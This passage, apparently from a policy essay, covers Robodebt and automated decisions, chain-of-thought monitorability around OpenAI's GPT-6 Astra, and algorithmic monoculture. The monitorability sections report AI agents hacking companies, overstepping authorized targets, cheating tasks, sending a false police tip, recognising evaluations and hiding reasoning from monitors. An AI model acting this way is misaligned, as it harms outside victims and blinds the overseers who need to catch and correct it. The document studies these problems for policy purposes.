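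### Robodebt

People subject to a decision have an advantage over any of these overseers, because they often know facts about the case that nobody else does. Australia wasted that advantage in a scheme known as Robodebt. Services Australia, the benefits agency, dates the scheme from a pilot in early 2015 to late 2019.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the tax office recorded their earnings for the whole year. The robodebt scheme compared the two to find people who had underreported. If it didn't have details for each fortnight, it divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that it then based the "debt" on the difference between this average and what the person had reported.

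That could create a debt for someone who owed nothing. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar someone earns above $100 (these rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple). A woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights, honestly reports that she earned nothing and gets the full benefit. Then she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and works for the other 13. She earns $26,000 over the year, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

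| | While unemployed | While working |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | None |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $500 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | None claimed |

On the averaged figures, she should have received 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or $50, in each fortnight when she was unemployed. The scheme would therefore calculate a debt of $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850, although she actually owes nothing.

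Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earns about the same all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. These are the sort of people who move on and off benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the public inquiry's final report, notes the inquiry's finding that averaging was both inaccurate and illegal, because it broke the social security law's rules for calculating income. A federal judge approving a settlement in 2021 said the scheme had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

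### What someone needs to contest a decision

Robodebt's model was about as interpretable as a model can be. The woman in the example would have spotted the mistake at once if the government had written to her, "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 in the first fortnight of July." To contest the debt, she needed notice of the decision and of how to challenge it, the data behind it, the rule used to calculate the debt from that data, and someone with the power to change the result.

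The letters gave people some notice, but early ones asked them to confirm their yearly income without making clear that the agency might spread it evenly across the year. Someone could confirm a correct yearly figure and so help create a false debt. A right to see the data is of limited use when people have to collect it themselves, and here they had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to disprove a debt that the agency was claiming.

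Some people nevertheless appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt but couldn't stop the agency from sending more letters. The tribunal's first tier made these rulings and didn't publish them, so other people with the same problem had no easy way to learn that it kept rejecting the method. The government didn't appeal to the second tier, from which the legal question could have gone to a federal court.

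The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts that the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it was facing a court challenge. The next year it settled a class action and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero. By then the method had been public knowledge for years. Appeals need to reach someone who can change the rule as well as the individual result. One way to do this is to make an agency publish every appeal decision that goes against it and explain why it still uses the same method.

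Making a model simple and being open about its use are therefore separate remedies. The agency's calculation, division by 26, was already simple, but that did not help the people who got these letters. If the agency had instead used a neural network to estimate each fortnight's income and printed the estimates, many people could have shown that the estimates were wrong without understanding the network. Simplicity matters more when the data are right but the rule is bad, as in a risk score that counts someone's postcode against her. She would then need to know how her postcode affected the score, which is hard to establish for an opaque model.

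American adverse-action notices and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act give people reasons, but neither by itself gives them an appeal. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that an independent member of Australia's parliament introduced a bill in September 2026 that would make federal agencies explain automated decisions to the people affected. The bill would also prohibit unlawful automation. Robodebt victims are still waiting for some of their compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government plans to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and from income tests, so the payments would not reduce anyone's benefits.

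### Can human oversight make things worse?

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by promising that a person will have the final say. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches depend on oversight that, according to the evidence, people mostly can't provide.

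An agency can get around the first by having an official click "approve". Discretion does little good if people use it badly, and Green cites studies in which American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and were harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score. The documents that call for meaningful oversight don't define it, and they often rely on explanations, which experiments like the one with the flats give little reason to trust. It is also odd for agencies to buy these systems because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch the systems' mistakes.

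Green's more original argument is that a useless safeguard does harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, the secret risk score discussed in the previous section, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing provided that they exercised their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if the score can't change a sentence, there's no reason to use it, and if it can, the worries about accuracy and fairness remain.

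Human oversight also gives agencies someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who had also said that the system was wrong about 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they weren't the ones who chose to buy the system.

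The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion. He mentions a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, and much of the other research involves volunteers with little at stake. Green doesn't say that agencies should take people out of the process, and his conclusion doesn't imply that they should. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* takes the more moderate position that laws requiring oversight should also set out the conditions that make it effective, but acknowledges that researchers can't yet say clearly what those conditions are.

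Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. The demand for evidence is the strongest part of the proposal, since an agency can test its own staff fairly cheaply. Public approval may achieve less than he hopes. Pandey and Saxena found that Detroit carefully documented its public consultation and then changed nothing.

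### Reasons as something people are owed

If an agency did the tests and found that explanations made no difference to accuracy, it could reasonably save money by dropping them from screens that only its caseworkers see, but not from a letter to someone who has just lost her income.

A court gives reasons for a prison sentence even if the sentence would be just as long without them. The reasons let the prisoner see whether the judge considered her evidence, decide whether to appeal, and compare her treatment with other people's. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which is her term for being able to represent themselves to the institutions that make decisions about them. On this view, giving someone no reasons wrongs her even if the decision is correct, because she has to live under a rule that she can't plan around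 or argue with. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly say that policymakers may want transparency on ethical grounds, for example to make sure that a model used in court doesn't rely on race.

This doesn't contradict Green, who objects to treating a caseworker's supervision as proof that a system is safe. He also warns that automation can leave people without notice or a real chance to inspect and challenge a decision. But giving reasons can legitimise a bad system too. A clear, polite letter about income averaging would have made Robodebt look more respectable even though the debts were unlawful, but it would also have let hundreds of thousands of people see exactly what to object to.

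A harder question is how much accuracy a government should give up to provide reasons. If a readable model makes eight more mistakes per thousand cases, as in the earlier example based on Hand's results, eight more people get the wrong decision so that everyone can have a true explanation, and those eight have a fair complaint. The loss is often smaller with tables of data, so governments will rarely have to give up that much accuracy. When they do, reasons should count for more where a wrong decision is serious and the person can correct it by pointing to a fact the agency missed, because the explanation may then help correct more mistakes than the simpler model adds.

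If people are owed reasons for a decision, those reasons must be the real ones. A language model could write a warm, convincing letter to every rejected claimant without any information about why the system rejected the claim. A claimant might be more satisfied with that letter than with a blunt list of the facts that counted against her, but she couldn't use it to challenge the real reasons for the decision.

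## Should advanced models be required to reason in readable text?

A model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, can reveal more than an explanation written afterwards, because the model often needs that text to reach the answer. Developers read it to catch misbehavior. But in September 2026 OpenAI released a model that can do much more of its reasoning without writing it down, and some researchers and lawyers want to stop this from going further. Companies should at least have to report how much reasoning their models can do without writing it down. It's harder to say whether governments should limit it, since nobody knows how much less capable a limit would make models.

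### Why a model's working can give it away

Most of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that produce each token, or small piece of text, by passing information up through a stack of layers. Information can't pass back down the stack, so if the bottom layer needs a result from the top layer for the next step, the model has to write that result as text, which then becomes part of its input. A model must therefore use its own text as scratch paper when a task needs a longer series of steps than its layers can perform.

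About forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere used this fact to argue for protecting readable reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper separates tasks on which a model has to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. A model can more easily stop writing out its reasoning on the second kind. Models that were about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack", but it is unclear how many of them needed to write out their reasoning to cheat.

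The working can also be more honest than the answer. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct answers, whatever the working contains, and use other training to make the answers look helpful and harmless. A bad intention can therefore show up in the working even if the model has learned to keep it out of the answer. Developers could lose this advantage if they also grade the working, because penalising what a model writes there can make the working less honest.

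Readable reasoning proved useful in July 2026, after several OpenAI models, working as agents, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford, a policy director at a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*). OpenAI has said that its automatic monitor, which reads such reasoning, would probably have caught the attack if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

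Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that some harmful actions need little reasoning, and that a model could write down only the innocent part of its thinking. They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards for new models, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. But the researchers thought a small loss of monitorability might be worth accepting for a dramatic improvement in a model's behaviour. They made no recommendation on showing the reasoning to the public, since a company might then train it to look good.

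*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that models' reasoning was hard to follow or incomplete at the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reasoning of five models, itself included, on hard questions they had answered correctly. It judged whether a person could follow the text and whether the text contained every step needed to reach the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over 99 percent on both, and the weakest model, Qwen3 235B, scored 97 and 95 percent. Results were similar when another Google model did the grading. Emmons and colleagues warned that these scores, measured under normal conditions, didn't show what a model could do if it tried to hide something.

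### Reasoning that never becomes text

A looped transformer can reason without writing out its steps. It passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it writes the next token. Kahn explains that each pass does some of the model's reasoning, but feeds back into the block a list of numbers that people can't read. Researchers call this recurrent depth, or opaque recurrence. The design is attractive because it lets a model of a given size do more with less computing power.

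Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a measure of how much reasoning a design can hide, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can do without passing through something a person could read. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *h* + log₂ *n* + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *h* is how many numbers make up the internal state for each token, and *n* is how many tokens the model is reading. The formula uses logarithms, rounded up, because adding *h* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *h* rounds. A model with 60 layers, *h* = 8,192 and *n* = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. The table shows how the design changes the depth.

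| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, answering at once | 5,160 |
| Ordinary model, after writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 5,160 |
| Same layers, looped four times for each token | 20,640 |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning passed on as numbers instead of text | 5,160,000 |

An ordinary model can solve harder problems by writing more text without adding to its opaque depth, because every long chain of steps has to go through the text. Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in text and has an opaque depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that.

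A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120, so a loop isn't alarming in itself. The worry is that developers can keep adding loops, whereas ordinary models have grown deeper only slowly. Redwood estimates that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of normal growth.

### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and announced that it was better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Another test, which drew on the Hugging Face attack, gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see if they would exceed their instructions. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, Sol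 went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

The evidence on monitoring comes from tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in which a second model, the monitor, tried to work out what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score depends on the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones it clears. If the two shares are multiplied, a monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

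When the monitor was given only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, material the testers had added to the question swayed Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that material. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, and a monitor given only answers and actions did better on Astra than on Sol overall. A monitor given everything, as OpenAI's working system is, still generally did worse on Astra.

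The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could do competition mathematics without writing any reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. When Astra did write out its reasoning, the institute could generally follow it, though the style was more compressed and more phrases were unclear. Astra was also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, which makes the text a less trustworthy record.

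These results make the good news about Astra's behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 100 tasks out of a million and the monitor catches 90 of them. A newer model misbehaves in 50, but the monitor catches only 35. The monitor flags fewer cases, but it also misses 15 instead of 10. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's tests don't show that this happened. Going beyond an authorized target should also be visible in a model's actions, so weaker monitoring probably can't explain the fall from 48 percent to zero.

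Astra may also have behaved better because it recognized the tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, or how closely the model follows people's intentions. OpenAI released Astra because it trusted its own alignment tests. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that some of OpenAI's key evidence of alignment came from reading the reasoning that had become less reliable.

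### The argument over the cause

Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if so, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the report had caused undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of loops so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki still expected monitoring to get harder, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

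TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that people on both sides had signed the 2025 position paper. Pachocki was an author, as was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who called Astra's ability to do hard mathematics "entirely in its head" extremely concerning.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over what it writes. It found that this control had grown along with the ability to work without writing. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, now speaks for OpenAI's side and attributes the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks the public evidence is consistent with architecture playing a significant part. Mowshowitz would have expected greater ability alone to raise the time on mathematics problems to 5 to 9 minutes. That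 is one person's extrapolation, but the actual figure, 30.9 minutes, is far higher. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI hasn't published the design.

Other companies have reported difficulties too. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful Mythos models, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its written reasoning than an earlier version. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but said that its reasoning was still legible and informative, and found no increase in the model's control over that text after accounting for length. If three companies have versions of the same problem, OpenAI's loops probably aren't the whole explanation.

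### Which steps mattered?

A fully written chain of thought may not show a reader why a model gave its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from there, and measured the share of runs that reached the same final answer. They defined a step's importance as how much it raised that share.

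In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first remark made no difference, but the second led it to find a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised its chance of reaching the right answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models, including some trained for the task, could pick out the important steps, which made up about 2 percent of the total. Of the steps these models ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent were important when the answer was wrong. When it was right, only 8 to 16 percent were, although about 72 percent was achievable given the noise in the measurements.

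The models that produced the reasoning were small, and most of the problems were mathematical. The measure also counts a step as having no effect if the model would have taken it every time, even if the answer depends on it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a readable chain of thought as a full explanation. A monitor can flag a plan to switch off a safety check without identifying the decisive sentence, but a claimant who wants to know why a system stopped her benefit needs the decisive reason, or she might appeal against one that made no difference.

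The study also offers some support for OpenAI's view of Astra. The right answer was the likely outcome from the first step to the last in 25 percent of responses at 1.7 billion parameters and 39 percent at 8 billion. The more capable models had often effectively solved the problem before they began to write. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so the study can't show how much of Astra's change came from ability.

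### Making companies report

The mildest policy is disclosure. In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman say developers should publish five indicators, chosen from 21 candidates. They also checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

| Indicator | What it would tell an outsider | Disclosed by the three companies |
|---|---|---|
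| Access to the reasoning and the basic design | Whether the model still needs to write its reasoning | Partly |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can read it | Partly |
| Faithfulness | Whether it reflects what the model did | Partly |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour a monitor misses | Partly |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Fully |

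Only qualified outsiders, such as government testers and accredited researchers, would get access, because rivals could use the raw text to train their own models. The other four also depend on this access, since nobody can check a company's faithfulness score without the text the company scored.

Davies and Bearman think companies could report every indicator, since each has already appeared somewhere. They are probably right, but "partly" reported can mean a test in a single subject, or a summary in place of the raw data. They don't specify which tests companies should run, to leave room for better ones and make the numbers harder to game. They acknowledge that different tests make it hard to compare companies. An outside evaluator who ran the same undisclosed test on every model could make the results easier to compare and harder to game.

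Disclosure also doesn't stop monitorability from declining. OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability, drew criticism for it and released the model anyway. But without the report, few people outside the company would have known about the decline. Shared reporting could help developers who want to keep reasoning readable but fear that competitors won't.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further, proposing that companies report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes they never release. Outside experts would check the companies' evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and run their own experiments. Each company would also publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability when designing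 new architectures.

Including prototypes is valuable because a company can drop a design more cheaply before it has built a product on it. Redwood also suggests that inspectors could verify depth without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. That protects trade secrets but relies on an employee being willing to speak up.

The EU already has a channel for such information. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model by the time they release it. According to TNW, the report must cover evaluations and safety measures and include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples alone might not show that a model had stopped writing out its reasoning, since it would still have inputs and outputs. The code gives transparency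 into the chain of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure, but it doesn't require companies to keep reasoning readable.

### Limits, purchasing rules and mandates

Some lawyers think readability should constrain what companies build. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it, because AI that no one can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents worked for days to get into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini hacked several companies.

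The argument is strong for cases like these. An agent that enters someone else's server by mistake may leave much the same log as one that does so deliberately. An investigator who can read the agent's reasoning has a better chance of telling the two apart and of finding out whether the developer should have foreseen the intrusion. People accept medicines whose workings they don't fully understand because of trial results, but test results may be less reliable for Astra, which, unlike a medicine, often seems to detect when it is being tested.

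As an absolute rule, though, the principle goes too far, because it would forbid even a small loss of readability in exchange for a large gain in capability. Korbak and colleagues were willing to make some trades of that kind.

A law could require advanced models to reason in text that people can understand, but that standard would be hard to define. If the law set a minimum readability score, companies would have a reason to train their models until the text passed, and Goodhart's law suggests that the score would then become a worse guide to what the models were doing.

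A limit on opaque serial depth avoids that problem because it applies to the model's design and puts no pressure on the words the model writes. Redwood, which proposes only that companies report depth, points out that they can calculate it before training. A company would therefore know whether a model was legal before paying to train it. A limit would also treat a 60-layer model that loops twice much like an ordinary 120-layer model, which is fairer than banning loops by name.

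The measure misses changes in training that make the text harder to read without altering the design. It also misses when agents that already reason in deep loops switch from sending each other text to sending numbers. And it can overstate the danger, as Redwood Research admits it does for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model whose high depth comes from long chains of very small calculations. A legal limit would need regular correction, and companies would probably build right up to it, as English householders did with the window tax. That matters less here if the limit is low enough to keep most of the reasoning in text.

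Governments could instead refuse to buy models whose reasoning they can't monitor. This would be easier to introduce than a law, and companies that didn't want government contracts could ignore it. But it wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

A strict rule in one country might also push research to another. If unreadable reasoning gives a large advantage, American companies that had to give it up could fall behind Chinese ones, and vice versa. An international agreement would deal with this, but each government would need to trust the other's figures. Interviews with employees may satisfy an auditor in California but not a rival state. An agreement seems possible only if the United States and China both conclude that they need readable reasoning to keep their own systems under control.

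### How large is the monitorability tax?

All these limits impose a monitorability tax, which is the efficiency or capability a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. This is separate from the legibility tax, which concerns a model's answers.

Nobody has measured the monitorability tax for the most advanced models. In 2025 policy researchers informally asked a group of technical AI safety specialists how much more efficient unreadable reasoning would be by the time AI could match people at most kinds of work. The median guess was ten times, but the guesses varied enormously. The researchers suspected that companies would abandon readable text if unreadable reasoning was more than about three times as efficient. Kahn reports that in existing studies looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. That makes them two to ten times as efficient,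 which puts the specialists' median guess at the top of the range.

If a readable agent costs ten times as much to run as an unreadable one, a company that can afford a million hours of work from the unreadable agent could afford only 100,000 from the readable one. Few companies would accept that voluntarily, but they might well accept paying 1.2 times as much for the sake of safety. OpenAI already bears a computing cost for monitoring its own systems, which TNW puts at 20 percent. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning, because hiding it makes the models harder for rivals to copy.

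A temporary ban might also leave the world with less time to adapt than no ban at all. Suppose unreadable reasoning offers a tenfold gain in efficiency, and without a ban companies would adopt it gradually over five years. Efficiency from this source would rise by about 58 percent a year, and regulators would get some warning of each year's models from those of the year before. If a ban instead holds for five years and then collapses, companies could get the whole gain in a few months, with far more computing power to apply it to.

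That is a valid objection to a ban with a fixed end date, but it is weaker against a limit on depth, which a regulator could raise in steps, waiting at each one to see whether monitoring still works. The delay would also be useful if researchers spent it learning to read models' internal states directly. But the regulator would have to keep control of the timetable while companies and rival governments pressed for more depth.

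### Can developers train for monitorability?

The tax may also be smaller than people feared in 2025, because monitorability seems to respond to training. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage after normal training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information. If *C* is the reasoning and *Y* the output,

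*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the reader's uncertainty about the output before seeing the reasoning, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Suppose a model is equally likely to do a task safely or unsafely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the reasoning lets someone predict the outcome with 90 percent confidence, 0.47 bits remain, and the reasoning has supplied 0.53.

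Anwar and Bakker tried this on three models with deliberately degraded reasoning and recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. In undamaged models, the training also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe behaviour. This doesn't show that the same training would restore Astra's monitorability, because repairing a known fault is easier than reversing a decline whose cause is in dispute. But it does suggest that developers could do more than leave the text alone. The method has to avoid the problem with grading the working, and it may do so because it rewards a connection between the text and the output rather than forbidding particular words.

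*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked models through training and found that monitorability was only weakly linked to ability. In one small model, the two rose together in mathematics, but in other subjects better performance often came with lower monitorability. These results count against the idea that more capable models must become harder to monitor, but they also show that improving ability won't reliably make models easier to monitor. Training the same small model only to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but much worse at its tasks.

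OpenAI is looking for training that encourages models to be monitorable without teaching them to hide things, and for ways to monitor their internal activity. It says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models stay aligned in unfamiliar situations. It didn't specify the limit when it released Astra. A published number would be more useful, particularly in California, where the state can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework.

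## Do common standards make AI less resilient?

If every AI company reported its models' monitorability in the same way, outsiders could compare the models. But a standard makes systems comparable by making them alike in some respect, and systems that are alike can fail together. Researchers call shared reliance on one system or method "monoculture".

A standard could create a lot of this risk if it covers how companies build their models, but creates little if it covers only what they report. Language models already share many mistakes, though, for reasons that seem to have little to do with regulation.

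### Corn with one weakness

A corn plant can pollinate itself because it has male flowers in the tassel at the top and female flowers in the ears. To produce hybrid seed, a company has to stop one of the two parent lines from doing this, and crews used to pull off the tassels by hand. In the 1960s seed companies saved that expense by using a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which left plants without working pollen. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85 to 90 percent of the corn grown in the United States in 1970 had this trait.

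The trait also made corn very susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease. Damage appeared in scattered Midwestern fields in 1969, and by late August 1970 the blight had spread from Florida to Minnesota and Ontario. It destroyed about 15 percent of the crop, a loss of $1 billion (at least $6 billion in 2015 dollars), according to *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017). Bauer puts the shortfall at about 700 million bushels, but that figure includes losses from drought.

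Planting many varieties of corn didn't protect farmers. Crops that differ in most ways can still share the one trait that makes them vulnerable, as the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains. Breeders hadn't known that Texas cytoplasm made corn vulnerable, Don Duvick of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred said in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984). *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* calls the outbreak an unlucky result of a useful technology, though textbooks often describe it as a blunder.

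The recovery was fast. Plant scientists had found the cause by late summer 1970, and two years later, after one cycle of seed production, average yields were 10 percent higher than ever before, according to Pataky (2020), in *The Corn Blight of 1970*. Seed companies could recover this quickly because they still had lines without the trait. Luck also helped, since resistant seed was still scarce in 1971 and Bauer attributes that year's mild outbreak mostly to the weather. The blight is clearer evidence about monoculture than the single-species forests are, because air pollution and poor sites also damaged the forests.

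### Three screeners or one

Suppose three employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates. If the three programs make their mistakes independently, about 8 of every 1,000 good candidates who apply to all three employers will be rejected by all of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the employers share one model, about 200 will be. An auditor who checked only one employer would find the same error rate in both cases.

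Most real systems fall somewhere in between. If two screeners each make a mistake with probability *p*, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two screeners each make a mistake with probability *p* = 0.2, the chance that both do is 0.04 when their mistakes are unrelated, 0.12 when the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 0.2 when they always fail together.

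*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this kind of arithmetic is misleading about hiring. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm may well be the first choice at the next, once the winner has been hired. The paper adds that a biased algorithm may be easier to find and fix when everyone uses the same one. The first argument is good as long as the number of places is fixed. It is weaker for loans or welfare benefits, because a lender that wrongly turns down a good borrower may not lend to someone else instead.

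Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated two hiring situations with real CVs and job descriptions. In the first, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Choosing at random would have left only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) without an interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. In the second, each employer had one job to fill, and applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the employers used the same model, because the favourites had several offers to choose from.

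### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Employers can be worse off sharing an algorithm even if it is more accurate than their own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can either have its own staff rank the candidates, which makes its mistakes independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same one to both. Each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

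Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to an employer. The staff rank the best one first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Under one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models, a firm's hire is worth the following on average.

| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

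Whatever the other firm does, each firm does better by buying the algorithm. So both buy it, and their hires are worth 61.8 on average, compared with 62.1 if neither had bought it. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 71.4 to 73.6, but the second firm has to take the runner-up from the same list, who is worth 50 on average. When both firms use their own staff, the second hire is worth 52.7, because the second firm's staff assess the candidates afresh and find some good people whom the first firm ranked too low.

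The proof depends on two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must be better, on average, than the second name on it. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it ranks candidates less accurately. If both conditions hold, then however good the staff are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The conditions don't always hold. In one standard ranking model, it makes no difference whether the firms share a ranking, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

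The loss also tends to be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the hires are worth about 4 percent less in total, and in another, with three firms, the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the staff, everyone gains. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

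Raghavan, who co-wrote the original proof, and Hedden now argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They accept that several different algorithms together contain more information than one of equal quality. But a vendor could keep that advantage by combining them into one shared algorithm, if that proved practical. This would work only if the algorithms made different mistakes.

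### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Kim and colleagues measured how often AI models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had been guessing. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

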